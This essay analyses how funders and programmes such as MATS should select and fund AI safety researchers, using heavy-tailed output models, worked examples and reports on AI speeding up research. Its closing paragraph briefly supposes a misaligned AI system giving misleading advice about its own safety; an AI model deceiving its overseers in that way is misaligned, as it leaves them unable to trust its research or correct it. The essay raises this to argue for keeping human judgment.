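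Nobody has measured r for AI safety. In the Q model of physicists' careers, citations to one paper correlate at 0.43 with the author's lasting personal factor, and the average over five papers correlates at 0.73 (both on a logarithmic scale). Many applicants in AI safety have only one or two papers, and citations are a weaker measure of the value of their work, so a test based on publications probably does worse. The correlation also tends to fall in later hiring rounds, because the remaining candidates are more alike.

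### Daniel and Todd's advice

Daniel and Todd made the main attempt to turn this kind of evidence into advice. They consider science the clearest case in which heavy tails are partly predictable, citing the Q model and the Math Olympiad results. In the summary for 80,000 Hours, Todd recommends investing heavily in advertising and selection when hiring for such work. He also thinks a small improvement in personal fit can justify changing careers, because moving from the 80th percentile of a field to the 90th or 95th could increase someone's expected output several-fold.

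Their own tables support a weaker version of this. If physicists differed only in Q, the top 1% would get only about 3% of the citations, as in thin-tailed jobs. Olympiad scores predict citations with an ex ante σ of about 0.5, so the top 1% of participants could also expect about 3% of the citations. Even in hindsight, a physicist at the 90th percentile has only about 1.5 times the career citations of one at the 80th.

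Combining several predictors should give forecasts that differ more between people than forecasts from a single predictor. But Daniel and Todd say that estimating a scientist's personal factor from citations requires about 15 years of their career, and few AI safety researchers have been publishing for that long.

Some readers of the review objected that citation gaps overstate what a funder gains by backing the best person, who may use the runner-up's work. Daniel replied that people who want to improve the world should care about results, whatever mixture of talent and luck produced them. That is reasonable, but a funder is paying for marginal value, which depends on the gap between the best person and the runner-up.

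This gap can be small even when tails are heavy. For example, if σ is again 2, a job has 100 applicants and r = 0.3, the top scorer's expected output is typically 4.5 times the median applicant's but only 24% above the runner-up's. If r is 0.6 instead, the gap to the runner-up is typically 54%.

The same arithmetic can help a manager decide whether to hold a three-year post open for six months to attract another 100 applicants. With r = 0.3, the best of 200 is typically about 15% better than the best of 100, which doesn't make up for losing a sixth of the time. With r = 0.6, the best of 200 is about 33% better, which more than makes up for the lost time.

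### Small grants first

Most promising people who receive grants will produce less than the funder forecast, even if the forecasts are right on average, because a few enormous successes raise the average far above the typical result. With σ = 2 and r = 0.3, only about one grantee in six will do better than forecast. If a funder backs three people, there is a 57% chance that none of them will reach the forecast.

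This favours starting with many small grants and adding money where the results are good. Ten three-year grants cost the same as 20 one-year grants followed by two more years for the best five. If r is 0.3 for applications and 0.6 once the funder has also seen a year's work, the second plan yields about 30% more output. With σ = 0.5 it yields only about 7% more, which might not justify the cost of the extra assessments or the disruption to the careers of the 15 people whose funding ends after one year.

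Trials work badly for slow research. A mentor at the MATS training programme pointed out that participants' careers benefit most from projects with visible results, even when their mentors would rather they spent the time thinking. The mentor had begun choosing people who would be happy to think for the whole three months. The mentor had spent almost all of a 2017 internship thinking, and it produced some blog posts.

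Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, thought the pressure might have eased because 75% of one cohort had received six-month extensions. But a trial that three-quarters of people pass does little to distinguish the best researchers from the good ones. A funder could run short trials for experimental work and give a few theorists several years of unconditional funding, accepting that most of them will probably find nothing.

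How much funding each successful researcher should get depends on how much extra money increases their output. Suppose that quadrupling anyone's budget doubles their output. Total output is then highest when funding is proportional to the square of each person's productivity, so someone twice as productive on the same budget should get four times as much.

These shares should be based on researchers' expected output rather than their past output. If luck explains half of the gap between two researchers' past output on a logarithmic scale, a ninefold gap in past output implies a threefold gap in expected output. Since the shares scale with the square of output, the stronger researcher should get nine times as much money. Using past output would make it 81 times as much.

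### Helpers and outsiders

Grants and trials usually reward work that carries the applicant's own name. Suppose a researcher spends a fifth of the week helping ten equally productive colleagues and raises each one's output by 5%. The group gains half of one person's output, more than the fifth that the helper gives up, but the helper's own record looks 20% worse. A funder who judges people only by their own records would discourage this kind of help.

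Among the immunologists who died, helpful scientists with modest records left a gap nearly as large as the stars did. A funder could look for such people by asking each grantee which person most improved their work. The answers would become less reliable once people knew that money depended on them, so it would be better to ask former colleagues who have nothing to gain. The funder could also pay for mentoring time directly.

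Supporting outsiders is harder, because the people who judge them often belong to the dominant school. In the discussion of Kidd's essay *AI safety undervalues founders*, a critic complained that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real technical problems. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two mentors, and that a committee of experts and feedback from past participants had informed the decision. He conceded that choosing the committee inevitably introduces some bias. The critic called MATS the best-run organisation they had encountered, but didn't accept deference to a committee as an excuse.

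One remedy is to give several judges their own budgets. Suppose three judges score one proposal 4, 4 and 4 out of 5, and another 5, 2 and 2. A committee that averages the scores will fund the first proposal, but the judge who gave the second a 5 could fund it from a separate budget. Separate budgets would also pay for more bad ideas, so they should probably be small. They would suit theorists better than experimenters, who may also need someone to negotiate access to an advanced model.

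### Founders and other roles

Kidd wants more founders partly because good ones recruit, train and employ many other people. Applications to MATS are growing by 80% a year from would-be researchers and 120% from would-be mentors, but the number of working researchers is growing by only 25%. At that rate the field would grow sixfold in eight years. Kidd would like it to grow between tenfold and a hundredfold in that time, which would require growth of 33% to 78% a year.

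Kidd acknowledges a conflict of interest as a founder. The figures show that many people want to join, but not that new organisations would use them well. One critic replied that existing organisations and companies could absorb plenty of people if size were the goal. The critic thought founders in AI safety need a deep understanding of the problem, because no market will correct them if they choose the wrong work.

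They also disagreed about whether fast growth lowers quality. Kidd thinks funders and training programmes can keep their standards high. The critic thinks rejected applicants will learn to look like good ones, which will make every sign of talent less reliable. In the worked example, that would lower r. If σ is 2 and r drops from 0.6 to 0.3, ten grants produce less than a third as much.

Evidence from MATS on whether stricter selection produces better cohorts is mixed. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and Kidd says that participants' technical ability has steadily improved. But acceptance rates would also fall if more people were learning to game the process. A participant in both the fourth and eighth cohorts remembered more very impressive people in the earlier one, and also more very incompetent ones. This is only one person's impression, but if it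 is right, stricter selection has removed some of the best people along with the worst, which is a bad trade if output is heavy-tailed.

Founders can also multiply harm. A person who had helped run recruitment workshops said the workshops' most obvious effect on any participant was that one left an unrelated job to help make OpenAI's models more capable. Kidd estimates that about 2% of MATS alumni do such work at leading companies.

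Another experienced mentor advised people to found organisations only after some time in the field. Kidd answered that this mentor had written few papers and had little mentoring experience when MATS first recruited them, but had since become one of the field's most valuable researchers and mentors. "This is a bet I would take again," Kidd wrote. The example shows that someone with a thin record can turn out to be exceptional, but Kidd chose it knowing how the bet had turned out.

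Founders are good candidates for small first grants with more money later, since forecasts about them are presumably poor. The case for founders also applies to managers, policy specialists and others whose work doesn't appear in papers. Suppose someone is at the 80th percentile as a researcher and the 95th as a manager, both roles are equally valuable on average, and the ex ante σ is 0.6 in each. Choosing management raises that person's expected contribution by about 60%. If research carries more status, many people in this position will choose it anyway.

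### As AI does more of the research

All these choices assume that people will keep doing most of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed public evidence on how quickly that is changing. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI assistance probably accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

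Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because the easiest discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it describes work on making models more capable, not safety research.

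If AI makes research labour ten times as fast while computing power stays the same, choosing the right experiments matters more. In Cotra's simple model, a tenfold increase in labour multiplies discoveries by √10, or about 3.2. Suppose one researcher used to make 10 discoveries and another, with 1.5 times the research taste, made 15. With AI they make 32 and 47. The better researcher's lead grows from 5 discoveries to about 16, so a funder should pay more for research taste, even though the ratio between the two researchers' output hasn't changed.

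Kidd thinks AI will increasingly replace or assist the people who mainly run experiments, and that mentors may then care more about whether applicants understand the overall problem.

On the other hand, AI could make researchers more equal. If it made everyone equally good at five of Shockley's eight abilities, such as writing and persisting with revisions, the top 1%'s share of output in the earlier example would fall from 12% to about 5%. If AI also supplied the judgment, researchers' output would differ little.

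That could happen soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Current models fall short. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on real work tasks. The best model in the *TASTE* study agreed with safety researchers about proposals only 60% of the time.

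It is not yet clear from the data whether AI tools widen the gap between the best researchers and the rest. A pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The experiment measured the benefit of a better model, so it doesn't show how much a better researcher adds.

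Differences between people were much wider in an analysis of 5,305 coding sessions by seven of METR's (2026) technical staff. The estimated time savings on tasks done with AI ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. But the staff presumably did different kinds of work, and the time each task would have taken without help was an AI model's guess. People may also give an agent tasks that they would otherwise have skipped, which saves no time.

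*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) has a larger sample, from mathematics. It found 1,712 papers posted between March and August 2026 whose authors disclosed substantive AI help with the mathematics. Of the 2,764 authors, 84% appeared on only one of these papers, about 1% on five or more, and one on 20. Ordinary publication counts over a few months are also very unequal, and the paper didn't compare these authors' output with what they produced before using AI.

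Uncertainty about timing favours people who can contribute within months. Someone who starts a five-year doctorate in 2027 will finish in 2032, long after Todd's extrapolated date for near-full automation. If AI progress slows, that training could still be very valuable, so a funder might support some doctorates but put most new money into shorter, renewable grants.

Safety research also has a reason to keep people with good judgment after AI has taken over most experiments. A misaligned AI system might give misleading advice about whether it is safe, so somebody has to decide how far to trust its research. This may take only a few people, but choosing them will be difficult because funders can't yet check most of their answers against what more capable systems do.
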